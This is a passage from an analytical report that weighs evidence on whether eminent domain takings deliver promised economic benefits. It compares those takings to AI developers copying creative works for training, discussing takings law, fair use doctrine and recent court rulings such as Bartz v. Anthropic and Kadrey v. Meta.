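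A null result like this means that the researchers could not detect an effect, which is weaker than showing that there was none. New York started only six or seven taking projects a year for all purposes, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain. The article doesn't give the size of the estimates or their margin of error, so a reader can't tell how large a gain might have gone undetected. The method could also miss some kinds of benefit. Extra tax revenue, for example, would benefit the comparison parcels as well as the redeveloped ones, and some of the projects were housing, which can meet its planners' goals without adding jobs on the site. New York is also an expensive city where developers rebuild land anyway, so takings might achieve more in a depressed city, although New London was depressed and the taking there didn't help.

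Still, the result is evidence against the kind of forecast that courts accept. Officials usually justify taking people's homes by promising hundreds or thousands of jobs, and if those jobs had regularly appeared on the land, the researchers would probably have seen them.

In the same records, takings for economic development in New York City became about 90% less likely after *Kelo*, even though the state never tightened its law. *Is the government exhausting its powers?* (Levine-Schnur, 2023) tested whether officials would instead use the freedom *Kelo* left them more aggressively. Levine-Schnur and Wagner think public anger restrained officials, but concede that the city may have run out of feasible projects or that new historic districts may have got in the way. One city's records can't separate these explanations.

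### Tax revenue across the states

Cities also promise tax revenue. To test this, Kerekes and Stansel (2014), in *Takings and Tax Revenue*, used the lawyer Dana Berliner's count of properties that governments took, or threatened to take, for private benefit. Berliner compiled the count from court decisions, public documents and news reports for 1998 to 2002 and for the year after *Kelo*. Kerekes and Stansel compared it with state and local revenue, as a share of personal income, at least two years later. They had 94 observations and adjusted for population, income, unemployment and other differences.

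Researchers found no significant relationship between the number of takings and the level of revenue. They confirmed an earlier finding that the seven states whose laws expressly allow such takings collect more revenue. But those states hardly used the power more than others did, so something else about them probably explains the higher revenue.

States with more takings also had slower revenue growth afterwards. A typical difference in takings (one standard deviation) was associated with growth about 0.75 percentage points lower over three years. This finding deserves little weight because it held for total revenue but not for taxes alone, and it disappeared under a method meant to deal with reverse causation, the possibility that governments take more property because their revenue is weak. Some tests using that method even linked takings to slightly higher tax revenue. Berliner's count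 for the first period also works out at only about 2,000 properties a year nationwide, which is unlikely to noticeably affect a whole state's revenue even if every project had gone well.

Another approach is to look at states that restricted such takings after 2005. *Have Post-Kelo Restrictions on Eminent Domain Influenced State Economic Development?* (Byrne, 2017) found no adverse effect on their employment or output. Carpenter and Ross reached a similar conclusion in *Do restrictions on eminent domain harm economic development?*, published by the Institute for Justice. If these takings were an important source of growth, the states that restricted them should have suffered. But many of the new laws were weak, so the studies may partly be measuring restrictions that prevented few takings.

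### Why a gain is hard to find

The economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, whose work Levine-Schnur and Wagner summarise, offer a theoretical reason for these disappointing results. In a market that works properly, a developer who can put land to better use than its owners do can afford to buy it. If the developer can't offer enough, the land is probably worth more to its owners, and forcing the sale makes society as a whole worse off. This is true even if the project creates jobs and tax revenue, because the land, the workers and the money all had other uses.

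A taking can raise welfare only where the market for land or labour is already distorted. For example, companies use too little land when a property tax discourages them from building, or when wages are higher than the unemployed would accept. A taking shifts some land to them, but it may shift too much, because owners who receive less than the land is worth to them are in effect subsidising the buyer.

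The model leaves out holdouts, so it doesn't address the case for taking land to build a road. It challenges the reasoning in *Kelo* that spillover benefits alone can justify a transfer. Arguments for AI training based on its benefits often take the same form. If a developer gains more from training on a set of books than their authors lose, it should normally be able to pay them and still come out ahead. The cost of finding and bargaining with so many authors is a market imperfection, but the claim that AI will create growth doesn't identify one.

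### Where takings did pay off

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from urban renewal, the federal programme that helped cities clear and rebuild run-down districts between 1949 and 1974. Washington awarded grants worth about $53 billion in 2009 money. *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States* (Collins and Shester, 2011) studied 458 cities. Cities chose whether to take part, and a declining city might have applied for more money than a thriving one, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. But a city could join only after its state had passed a law permitting it, and some states took years longer than others for reasons that had little to do with their cities' prospects. Collins and Shester used these delays as a natural experiment.

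Five extra years of eligibility for urban renewal were associated with 3.6% higher median property values and 1.2% higher family incomes in 1980, as well as greater population growth. The estimated effects on employment and poverty were also favourable but too imprecise to rely on. A similar check using about 1,500 rural counties, which the programme should hardly have affected, showed no relationship. According to Pacific Standard's *Urban Renewal's Record Shows It Wasn't All Bad*, the estimates imply that without its early start and generous funding, Baltimore would have had 5% lower property values and 6% fewer people in 1980.

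This is good evidence that large-scale clearance can help a city, but it can't isolate the effect of the takings, because the federal money also paid for planning, repairs and building-code enforcement, any of which might have contributed. The clearance also did great harm. By 1966, officials had approved the demolition of more than 400,000 housing units and the removal of more than 300,000 families, just over half of them nonwhite. Collins and Shester say theirs is not a full account of costs and benefits. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews research on local economic policy, cautions that citywide averages can hide harm to particular neighbourhoods, and that the result is more positive than is typical for such policies.

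Lowe Down's *Divided by Design?* addresses part of that concern with census data broken down by race, which show lasting improvements in income and poverty rates among Black populations. But a census counts whoever lives in a place at the time, so it can show that a neighbourhood became richer without showing what happened to the families who had to leave.

*Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality* (Chen and Yeh, 2016) uses the random assignment of judges to cases in federal appeals courts. Judges with certain backgrounds side with the government in takings cases more often than other judges do, so which regions get rulings that make takings easier depends partly on chance. Chen and Yeh examined more than 134 decisions on physical takings between 1975 and 2008. After rulings for the government, the economy and house prices grew faster for four years. Members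 of racial minorities also became more likely to lose their homes, to be unemployed and to live in public housing.

These cases covered takings of every kind. The gains were largest in construction, transport and government, and highway building increased, so the cases are better evidence for the benefits of roads than of office parks. An AI developer might reply that a general-purpose model is closer to a road, because thousands of other businesses can build on it. That is a reasonable argument, and probably a better one for the industry than any comparison with New London. But it also brings in Chen and Yeh's less welcome finding that overall growth did not protect the people who lost property.

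### Why the forecasts went wrong

Some of the failures were bad luck. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended a plan for a new stock exchange complex in New York, and the crash of 2008 stalled Atlantic Yards. But the forecasts also came from organizations with an interest in the projects going ahead. General Motors supplied the job projection for Poletown and wrote the specification that led the city to choose it. In New London, the development corporation that stood to control the land drew up the plan. The Institute for Justice argues that cities and developers exaggerate to win support, and no doubt some do, but forecasts can be too high even when nobody lies. If several companies make honest guesses and officials choose the most impressive, they will tend to choose an overestimate. AI companies are in much the same position when they predict the benefits of their own products.

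Deferential courts did not correct these forecasts, and nobody seems to have routinely checked them later. Kerekes and Stansel relied on a tally drawn partly from news articles, and much of what Hoffman knows about the failed projects comes from local newspapers.

The companies were also free to miss their targets. General Motors gave Detroit no job guarantee, and a dissenting judge warned in 1981 that its managers would set employment by reference "not to the rate of regional unemployment, but to profit". The company broke no law by employing 3,600 people, because the figure of 6,150 was only a projection.

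North Carolina has at least tried to recover some money. In 2022 the state pledged $450 million to help the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast build an electric vehicle plant and took dozens of homes and a church for the site, according to the Independent Institute's *Kelo's Legacy* (2026), an opinion piece by a long-standing critic of such takings. VinFast delayed the project, cut its job forecast and never built the plant. The state is suing the company for $80 million, but winning would not return the homes to their former owners.

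## Does takings law apply to copying creative work?

Defenders of AI training raise four objections to the comparison with eminent domain, and all four have some force. The first is that the families in New London and Detroit lost their homes, while a novelist whose book ends up in a training set still has the book, can go on selling it, and may never find out it was used. Defenders also argue that a fair use takes nothing the author owned, that copyright exists to serve the public in any case, and that a model only learns from a work, as a reader does.

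### The author still has the work

Texas judges considered the point about possession in a dispute over a photograph. Jim Olive, who sells aerial pictures of Houston through his website, alleged that in 2012 the University of Houston downloaded one, stripped out the credit and copyright notice, and put it on several web pages to promote its business school. Olive didn't discover this for years. The university removed the picture when he complained but paid him nothing. States are generally immune from copyright claims for money, so Olive argued instead that the university had taken his property.

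The Supreme Court of Texas rejected the claim in *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021). The judges reasoned that Olive's property was his bundle of legal rights in the picture, and he still had all of them. He could use the picture, license it, sell the copyright, and get a court order against anyone who copied it, including the university. The judges contrasted this with a 2015 case about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. That was a per se taking, which requires the government to pay without any weighing of circumstances, because the growers lost every right in those raisins. The judges held that infringing a copyright is not a per se taking, because the infringer doesn't take the copyright away.

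In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court's pesticide case, Monsanto also still had the research data that others used, and could develop new products from it. The justices called this irrelevant, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage of having it when competitors don't. An AI developer would answer that a trade secret is worthless once everyone knows it, whereas a copyright survives copying. That is true, and it explains why one university's use of one photograph did Olive limited harm. But if every developer could train on every work without permission, authors could no longer sell permission to train on their work. The Texas judges were ruling on a single infringement, and they expressed no view on whether government copying could ever go far enough to be another kind of taking.

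An author still has the work after a developer copies it, which mostly affects how much the author has lost. This is a good reason for the developer to owe a novelist much less than the novel's value, but a weak reason to owe nothing.

### A fair use takes nothing the author owned

Copyright has always had exceptions, including fair use. An author never had the right to prevent fair uses, so a developer whose copying is fair use takes nothing from the author. Similarly, a state does not have to compensate a landowner when it stops them from creating a nuisance, because the owner never had a right to create one.

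This is legally correct, but it helps only after a judge has decided that training is fair use, and developers cite the promised public benefit as one reason that it is. Dismissing the comparison with eminent domain because training is fair use therefore assumes the answer to the question the comparison was meant to test.

Letting officials define property out of existence is also risky. In *Monsanto*, the Environmental Protection Agency argued that it hadn't taken the company's trade secrets, because federal law had displaced any rights the company had under Missouri law. The justices replied that this "proves too much", because if Congress could cancel property rights that way, the Takings Clause would protect nobody.

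Shimel, the publisher, raises a similar worry about the AI cases under the heading "Private Property by Judicial Redefinition". The phrase is too strong if it means that a ruling for the developers would abolish a settled right. In a 2010 case about Florida beaches, four Supreme Court justices, one short of a majority, thought judges could commit a taking by declaring that an established property right no longer exists. Authors would have trouble showing a taking even under that view, because fair use has always been open-ended and no court had promised them control over training.

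### Copyright exists for public progress

The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On one reading, the government can therefore narrow copyright when it gets in the way of progress. Lee (2025) took a moderate form of this position in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, arguing that the national interest in AI is a reason for courts and Congress to be cautious about restricting training.

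American judges largely accept the premise that copyright is a government grant. The Supreme Court treated it as a creation of statute in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834). The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023), a case about compulsory deposit of books, that copyright "is not a natural right" but a benefit that the government can grant on conditions. *Thinking About an Old Copyright Case and Generative AI*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, argues that the American record is full of natural-rights ideas despite *Wheaton*, and that technology which displaces human beings isn't progress. The historical claim is plausible, but the post's definition of progress will only convince people who already agree with it.

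The US Constitution empowers Congress to promote progress by giving authors exclusive rights to their work for a limited time. The drafters expected this control to produce the public benefit. A developer who argues that suspending it would benefit the public more may be right, but has to provide evidence.

Creating a right doesn't by itself entitle the government to withdraw it freely. Much of the private land in the United States began as a government grant. In an 1881 patent case, the Supreme Court said in passing that the government could no more use a patented invention without paying than it could use land it had granted to a private buyer. That comment was about patents, but the same reasoning would cover copyrights.

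### Models learn patterns, as readers do

Lemley and Casey (2021) gave the fullest early version of this objection in *Fair Learning*. It builds on the rule that copyright doesn't cover ideas, facts or patterns. A developer who wants a self-driving car to recognise stop signs needs photographs of stop signs, but has no interest in how the photographers lit or framed them. Lemley and Casey argue that copying a work only to get at the parts copyright doesn't cover should usually be fair use. They also argue that a training set is likely to contain millions of works with thousands of owners, and a developer can't license them all, so enforcing copyright would prevent the use without getting the owners paid.

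They think, however, that fair use becomes a much harder question when a developer trains a system to copy expression, such as a program that writes songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They also find it reasonable to require developers, where possible, to license a comprehensive database that one company has already compiled.

Whether copying counts as fair use can depend on whether licensing is practical. Scientists at Texaco photocopied journal articles as a convenient way to keep the ideas at hand. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled that this wasn't fair use, partly because publishers had set up a system through which Texaco could have paid for the copies.

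In his testimony, Lee applied the argument to later chatbots. He said that training uses works to develop a technology, while their authors meant to entertain or educate people. But he thought that if a model routinely reproduces the works it was trained on, even the training might not be fair, because the developer has not built in adequate safeguards.

Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, rejects the comparison with human learning in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), arguing that words such as "learn" and "know" mislead people into treating a program as a mind. In earlier technology cases, judges excused copying that served a functional purpose, such as Google's copying of books so that people could find information about them. But developers of generative AI copy works for the expression itself, to build systems that produce more of it, and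 the results compete with the originals.

Some of Charlesworth's technical claims are too strong. She writes that an AI model stores the works in encoded form, but researchers who made 175 million targeted attempts to extract training pictures from image generators obtained only 94 near-identical copies. She also says that a model's output is limited by the content of its training, which is hard to reconcile with a model disproving an unsettled mathematical conjecture. But her main argument doesn't depend on either claim. A developer who wants a model to write good novels trains it on novels because of how novelists write, and Lemley and Casey concede that this is the difficult case. Lemley and Charlesworth have both had clients in these disputes. Lemley has defended the image-generator company Stability AI against artists, and Charlesworth wrote a brief for the publishers' trade association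 in *Valancourt*.

Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, accepts the comparison between AI training and human learning and asks what human learners pay. People who learn to write by reading buy books, pay for subscriptions, sit through advertisements, or borrow from libraries that bought the books. Some exceptions make learning cheaper, but no rule lets people copy whatever they like because they are learning from it. If the comparison holds, AI developers should expect to pay as human learners do.

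This argument shows at most that developers should pay what readers pay. A reader buys a book once, at the shop price, and owes nothing more for what she learns from it. A developer who bought one copy of every book would have paid the same price per book, and probably far less than the price of a training licence. To justify a further fee, Brauneis needs his other argument, that copyright leaves reading, listening and watching free because it assumes that human beings do them within human limits. He thinks training probably exceeds those limits. He seems right about scale, since no reader can absorb millions of books and then write for millions of customers at once.

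Brauneis does have some sympathy for developers who copy works without a license to find out whether a technique works at all, because investors won't pay to license millions of works without evidence that the result will be valuable. On that view, developers' need to copy without permission is greatest during early research and declines once they have a product to sell.

The patterns in a novel are like public land behind a private farm. Everyone is entitled to use the land, but the only way to reach it may be across the farmer's field. Under takings law, the government can take a strip of the field for a road, but it has to pay the farmer. A developer who wants only the unprotected patterns in a novel still has to copy the protected words to get them. Lemley and Casey agree that such copying can infringe, but they rely on fair use to let developers do it without paying.

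### Is a copyright property that the government can take?

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets, though they are intangible, to the extent that state law treats them as property. The Court noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt owner's trade secrets pass to the trustee. Paul Heald and Michael Wells, two law professors whom the Texas judges quote, reasoned that if the clause covers trade secrets, one of the weakest forms of intellectual property, it must also cover copyrights.

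The Supreme Court has not settled whether takings law applies to copying creative work. *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) came closest. Videographer Frederick Allen had filmed the salvage of Blackbeard's ship, and North Carolina used his footage without permission. The justices wrote that "copyrights are a form of property", but they held that Allen couldn't sue the state for infringement because Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from such suits.

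Allen went back to a lower court and argued that the state had taken his property. A judge let that claim proceed in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Nixes Blackbeard Ship Copyright Suit Revival* (2026), an appeals court ended the case in January 2026 because Allen should have raised the argument before his case first went to the Supreme Court. The appeals court therefore didn't decide whether a state takes a work by copying it. Allen then asked the Supreme Court to give him until 20 July 2026 to seek another review.

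In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System*, the Texas judges assumed that copyright is property and still ruled against Olive. Justice Brett Busby agreed with the result in a concurring opinion, but thought that judges need clearer rules for intangible property because they developed the existing ones for land. He also noted that the Texas constitution requires payment for property "applied to" public use, a phrase Olive had not relied on. Busby asked whether a state university would owe compensation if it had a textbook copied without permission and gave it to students across Texas for free.

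The owner won in *Valancourt*, but for a narrower reason. Valancourt Books is a small press that James Jenkins and his husband run from their home in Richmond, Virginia. It prints rare fiction to order. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded a free copy of each of 341 of its books for the Library of Congress and threatened a fine of up to $250 per book. It later cut the list to 240. Jenkins estimated that complying would cost more than $2,500 and offered to sell the books to the government at cost.

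The government argued that the books were given in exchange for copyright. That described the law well until 1976, because authors had to deposit copies to gain or keep a copyright. Congress then made copyright automatic and let owners who refuse to deposit copies keep their copyright but pay a fine. Valancourt therefore got nothing in return for its books, and the judges held that the demand was a taking. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, and a district court entered final judgment for the press in 2026.

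This reasoning would make it hard to defend unpaid training as what the public gets in return for granting copyright. Congress can set conditions when it grants a right, but the owner has to know about them and receive something in exchange. Nobody told authors that copyright was conditional on letting others use their work to build commercial software.

However, the ruling covers only physical books, and the judges declined to decide whether demanding electronic copies would also be a taking. As Copyhype stresses, owning a copy is different from owning the copyright, so the Library of Congress can't reprint the books it receives. It is a little odd that a state must pay for a paperback it demands, whatever its reasons, but on the Texas court's view may owe nothing for copying the novel printed inside.

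### Who pays when a government copies

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), lets copyright owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government infringes their work. If a company infringes while copying for the government with its authorisation or consent, the owner can't sue the company, but the United States has to pay the same compensation.

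This statute is the owner's only route against the federal government. According to Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026), an appeals court ruled in June 2026 that a computer scientist couldn't present a copyright dispute as a takings claim instead. The owner's position therefore depends heavily on who did the copying:

| Who copied the work | What the owner can usually get |
|---|---|
| The US government, or a company copying for it with its consent | Compensation from the United States |
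| A state body | A court order to stop, but no damages |
| An AI developer acting for itself | Damages or a court order, unless the copying was fair use |

AI developers want to owe nothing in the case described in the third row. Of these copiers, only the national government has promised to pay for the works it uses, and it has by far the best claim to be acting for the public.

### Who may authorise the copying

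A railroad or pipeline company can use eminent domain only because a legislature has delegated that power to it, and no known American statute delegates a similar power to AI developers. Under the Copyright Act, an attempt by any government body to seize an author's copyright has no legal effect unless the author has already transferred the right voluntarily.

Section 1498(b) comes closest to a delegation. If the government needed a company to train a model on copyrighted books for national defence, it could authorise the copying, and the authors would seek compensation from the United States. In a footnote, the Justice Department's lawyers disclaimed any government authorisation of OpenAI's copying, apparently as a precaution against having to pay under this statute.

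The footnote is also probably accurate, since OpenAI built its models to sell access to them. But it fits poorly with a brief about military strength and competition with China. Shimel is right on this point, which he makes in his paper under the heading "Public When It Needs an Exemption, Private When the Bill Arrives".

Developers would say they don't need a delegation because fair use already authorises anyone to copy, within limits. Charlesworth thinks an exemption as broad as the one developers want is a major policy choice that belongs to Congress. Lee instead advised Congress to wait while the courts decide the cases, because fair use depends on the facts of each one.

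Experience with land supports Charlesworth's view of who should decide, but not necessarily of what they should decide. A legislature can set conditions that a judge deciding one lawsuit can't, such as a fee for all authors or a duty to disclose sources. Lee's approach avoids fixing rules for a technology that is changing quickly, but it lets developers continue copying in the meantime, and any author who wants to object has to pay for a lawsuit.

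Developers might even do better with a statute authorising the use than with a fair use defence. In *Monsanto*, the justices said that an owner can't get a court order to block a taking that the law has authorised if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. An AI company that loses on fair use has no such protection and could be ordered to stop using the works or to destroy its model.

### Would a law making all training legal be a taking?

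Suppose Congress declared that training an AI model on any published work infringes no copyright, and required no fee. An author could argue that the law itself was a taking. Judges would probably apply the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the law's economic impact on the owner, how far it interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. In that case, a railway company challenged New York's refusal to let it build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The company lost, and most authors probably would too.

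The economic impact would be modest for most authors, who would lose only the chance to license their work for AI training and could still sell books, film rights and translations. Judges consider what the owner still has as well as what was lost. John Cross, a law professor whom the Texas judges cite, thinks an owner should be compensated when government copying destroys most of a copyright's value, but he expects that to be rare. A news archive or picture library that earns much of its income from AI licences would have a stronger claim than most authors.

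Expectations decided *Monsanto*, and the Court's treatment of them turned on dates. Monsanto had submitted data to the government over many years under changing rules:

- **Before October 1972**, the pesticide statute promised nothing about secrecy, so the company had no reasonable expectation of it.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978**, the statute guaranteed that the agency would not disclose trade secrets or use them for a rival's application without consent. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
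- **After September 1978**, the company knew that rivals could eventually use its data, and chose to submit it anyway.

By the same logic, authors who published after Congress legalised training would have almost no claim, because they would have known the rule. Those who published earlier could compare their position to Monsanto's in the middle period, because the Copyright Act guaranteed them the exclusive right to copy their work. But that right was always subject to fair use, and few people who wrote a novel in 1995 expected income from AI companies. The authors could reply that copyright owners have often been paid for uses nobody foresaw, such as home video. That is a fair point, but judges have usually required a more specific expectation than a general hope of future income.

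The character of the law would depend on how Congress wrote it. Governments can generally change economic rules without paying everyone who loses from the change, and the Copyright Act already contains many exceptions for libraries, teachers and others. A rule that anyone could use, including universities and small firms, would look like another such exception. If Congress wrote the rule for a few companies, it would look more like a transfer from one set of owners to another. Busby suggested that the usual tolerance for general regulation doesn't extend to a government that singles out intellectual property to appropriate it.

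An author might also struggle to find a court that could hear the claim. The June 2026 ruling confines copyright claims against the United States to section 1498(b), which covers infringement. If Congress had made training legal, there would be no infringement. An author might avoid this problem by claiming that the new law was itself a taking, but judges don't seem to have decided the question.

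Requiring reasonable payment would remove most of the constitutional doubt about a law that let AI developers copy creative work without consent. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said the company would have no takings claim if the statute's arbitration scheme made up for its loss. An exemption without payment would probably survive too, so the Constitution is unlikely to settle whether creators should be paid.

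The comparison therefore fails as a legal claim against AI developers. They aren't governments, copying isn't seizure, and even a law passed for their benefit would probably be valid. The comparison also exaggerates the harm to any one author, who loses a fee and the power to refuse, not a home. It is much stronger on authority and payment. A company that takes land for the public needs permission from a legislature, and when a company copies for the government, the government is responsible for paying the copyright owner. AI developers appeal to the public good without legislative permission or government payment, and their legal case for copying this way rests entirely on fair use.

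## How have courts weighed public benefit in AI training cases?

American judges consider public benefit when they decide whether fair use allows AI developers to copy work without permission. But in the main AI rulings so far, the developers that won did so because of how their software used the works and how little harm the authors could prove. None of those judges excused training because of the medicines or economic growth that AI might bring.

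### The four factors

None of the four factors in the Copyright Act mentions the public good, but judges have found a place for it in each.

| Factor | What the judge asks | How public benefit can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Is it commercial? Does it do something new with the work? | A new purpose gives the public something the original didn't |
| Nature of the work | Is it factual or creative? Has the owner published it? | The public gains when facts circulate freely |
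| Amount used | Did the copier take more than the purpose required? | A useful purpose can justify copying a whole work, if it needs the whole |
| Effect on the market | Would this kind of copying, if widespread, reduce the work's sales or value? | A judge may set the gains from the copying against the owner's losses |

Lawyers call a use "transformative" if its purpose or character differs from the original's. The standard example is Google's scanning of millions of library books. Readers could search the books but see only short extracts, so the tool helped people find books without replacing them. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that transformation is a matter of degree and that judges must weigh it against the commercial nature of the use.

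The explicit balancing of benefits against losses comes from *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write apps for Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java code, mostly the labels that programmers use to call ready-made functions. It had discussed a licence with Sun, which owned Java, but they never agreed on terms. Oracle bought Sun and sued Google for billions of dollars. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use.

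Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that judges applying the fourth factor must consider "the public benefits the copying will likely produce". He suggested asking whether those benefits relate to copyright's aim of encouraging new creative work, and how important they are compared with the money the copyright owner probably lost. In his view, letting Oracle enforce its copyright would have allowed it to limit the creativity of future programmers.

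An AI developer can quote this passage, but it offers limited support. Breyer wrote about the benefits of *the copying*, which may be much smaller than those of the finished product. He asked, only as an example, whether the benefits related to new creative work, and cautioned that such questions aren't always relevant. That example fits a novelist who drafts with a chatbot better than it fits a stronger defence or a new drug. Android had also been on sale for more than a decade, so the justices could see what programmers had done with it. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the majority had badly undercounted the losses. He noted that Samsung had once paid Oracle $40 million for a Java licence and later paid about $1 million.

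Judges have since found that a real public benefit was not enough to justify copying. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, scanned printed books and lent the scans free online, one reader at a time for each physical copy. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against it in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The judges accepted that readers gained from free books but thought the practice would weaken authors' incentive to write. Copyright is meant to balance readers' access with that incentive, and the court did not treat the gain to today's readers as sufficient by itself.

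### Who has to prove it

The copier has to prove fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court called fair use an affirmative defence, meaning the defendant must raise it and support it with evidence. The Court added that a defendant would find this hard without favourable evidence about the market for the work.

Eminent domain nearly reverses this burden, and in *Kelo* the Court deferred to the city over the owners' objections. An AI developer can't formally rely on that kind of deference. But no court has decided how probable or how large a benefit must be to count under the fourth factor. Breyer's word "likely" suggests that a mere possibility isn't enough, but he didn't elaborate.

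The main AI rulings came at summary judgment, where a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. The developer formally has to prove its case, but if it produces evidence that an author's sales haven't suffered, the judge may accept its account unless the author has evidence to the contrary. Authors have lost for this reason.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic kept an internal library that included books by Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, who write thrillers and non-fiction. It had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw them away. It used some of the books from the library to train Claude.

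Judge William Alsup considered each use separately in his ruling of 23 June 2025. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also found the scanning fair, because Anthropic had bought the paper books and only replaced them with digital copies. He did not extend fair use to the pirated library. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning on training.

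The authors had argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. He wrote that copyright seeks to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition. This is a traditional public-benefit argument, but it rests on comparing a model to a pupil. Alsup made no finding about whether the extra books would be any good or whether human authors would keep writing.

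Alsup also called the technology among the most transformative that many people would see in their lifetimes, but its value didn't excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated books. He doubted that any copier could ever show that it was reasonably necessary to download from a pirate site something it could have bought. Courts in land cases usually leave the question of necessity to officials, but Alsup considered it himself and found against Anthropic.

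The ruling has two limits. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, which Anthropic had filters to prevent, and Alsup said a case about infringing output would be different. The ruling also came from a trial judge, so it does not bind other courts.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later, in the same federal district, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had looked into licensing books to train its Llama models but downloaded them from pirate libraries instead. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but disagreed sharply with him about its effect on the market.

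Chhabria thought the strongest objection to training was market dilution, in which a model floods the market with works that compete with human ones without copying any of them. He wrote that teaching children to write is not remotely like training a model that lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought machine-written romance or spy novels might crowd out a little-known writer while barely affecting a famous one.

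Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely raised the argument and had offered no real evidence for it. Meta's experts had found no effect on the authors' sales and couldn't get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books. Chhabria stressed that he had decided only that these thirteen plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and hadn't built a record for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. He thought that copying protected works without permission to train a generative model would be illegal in many cases.

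Judge Chhabria answered the benefit argument more directly than any other judge has. Meta had warned that the public interest would suffer badly if developers couldn't train on copyrighted text without paying. If Meta meant that this would halt the technology, Chhabria wrote, "This is nonsense." He reasoned that the companies expected their products to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, and would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed.

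Chhabria accepts that AI may be enormously valuable and denies only that developing it requires copying without payment. Similarly, if a city says a new road will enrich the whole region, that is a good reason to build the road, but also to think the city can afford the land. His argument is weaker for other developers because he was describing Meta. A university laboratory or a small company doesn't expect to earn trillions of dollars, and a ruling written with Meta's budget in mind could be hard on both.

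Judges Alsup and Chhabria both favoured developers on one point by refusing to count the licence fees that Anthropic and Meta hadn't paid the authors. The reasoning is that an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled it to charge one, which is the question the judge has to decide. Without these fees, the owner can have little harm left to show, and even a modest public benefit could outweigh it. Other judges have since counted the fees.

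### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office published its own analysis in May 2025, a few weeks before the two California rulings. It expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. A researcher who trains a model for analysis, with no effect on the market for the works, would probably qualify. A company that makes commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing material, especially if it got the works illegally, would go beyond what fair use has allowed.

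The US Copyright Office found strong public benefit claims on both sides, since people gain from AI and also from the books and music that copyright encourages, and it treated neither claim as decisive. It accepted market dilution as a harm, while admitting that this was new ground. It also proposed counting lost licence fees as a harm wherever licensing is available or feasible. Where the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work are insurmountable, there is no licensing market to damage, and the fourth fair use factor may favour the developer.

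Under that rule, a developer that makes the industry's claim that licensing is impossible would have to prove it for particular kinds of work. This would probably help a developer that trained on millions of abandoned blog posts and hurt one that trained on a newspaper with a licensing department. The report is not binding, and the Office released it as a pre-publication version, but it is the most careful official analysis of the question. It gives noticeably less support to the benefit argument than the Justice Department's brief supporting OpenAI does.

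### Thomson Reuters v. Ross in the trial court

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that lawyers could ask questions in ordinary English. It would answer with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. To teach the program what a good answer looked like, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

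The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of the legal points in each opinion and link them to the relevant passages. The "great" answer was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

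Stephanos Bibas (2025), an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, ruled on the case twice. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury. He was reluctant to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material was good for the public, and thought the value of an AI system would usually show up in the ordinary fair use factors, for example in whether the public could use it free and whether it took over other creators' markets. He thought a separate assessment of AI's benefits was unlikely to be useful yet.

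This was a sensible way to avoid guessing about the future. Witnesses can describe whether a tool replaces the original or whether people can use it for free, but a judge would have to choose between experts to decide whether AI is good for humanity.

In February 2025 Bibas changed his mind about sending the case to a jury and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. He found that Ross's use was commercial and not transformative, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw. The second and third fair use factors favoured Ross, since headnotes involve little creativity and Ross's customers never saw them. The fourth, which he considered the most important, favoured Thomson Reuters. It covered both the market for legal research and a potential market for data to train legal AI. Ross had the burden of proving that the training-data market didn't exist or that its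 copying wouldn't affect that market, and it hadn't done so.

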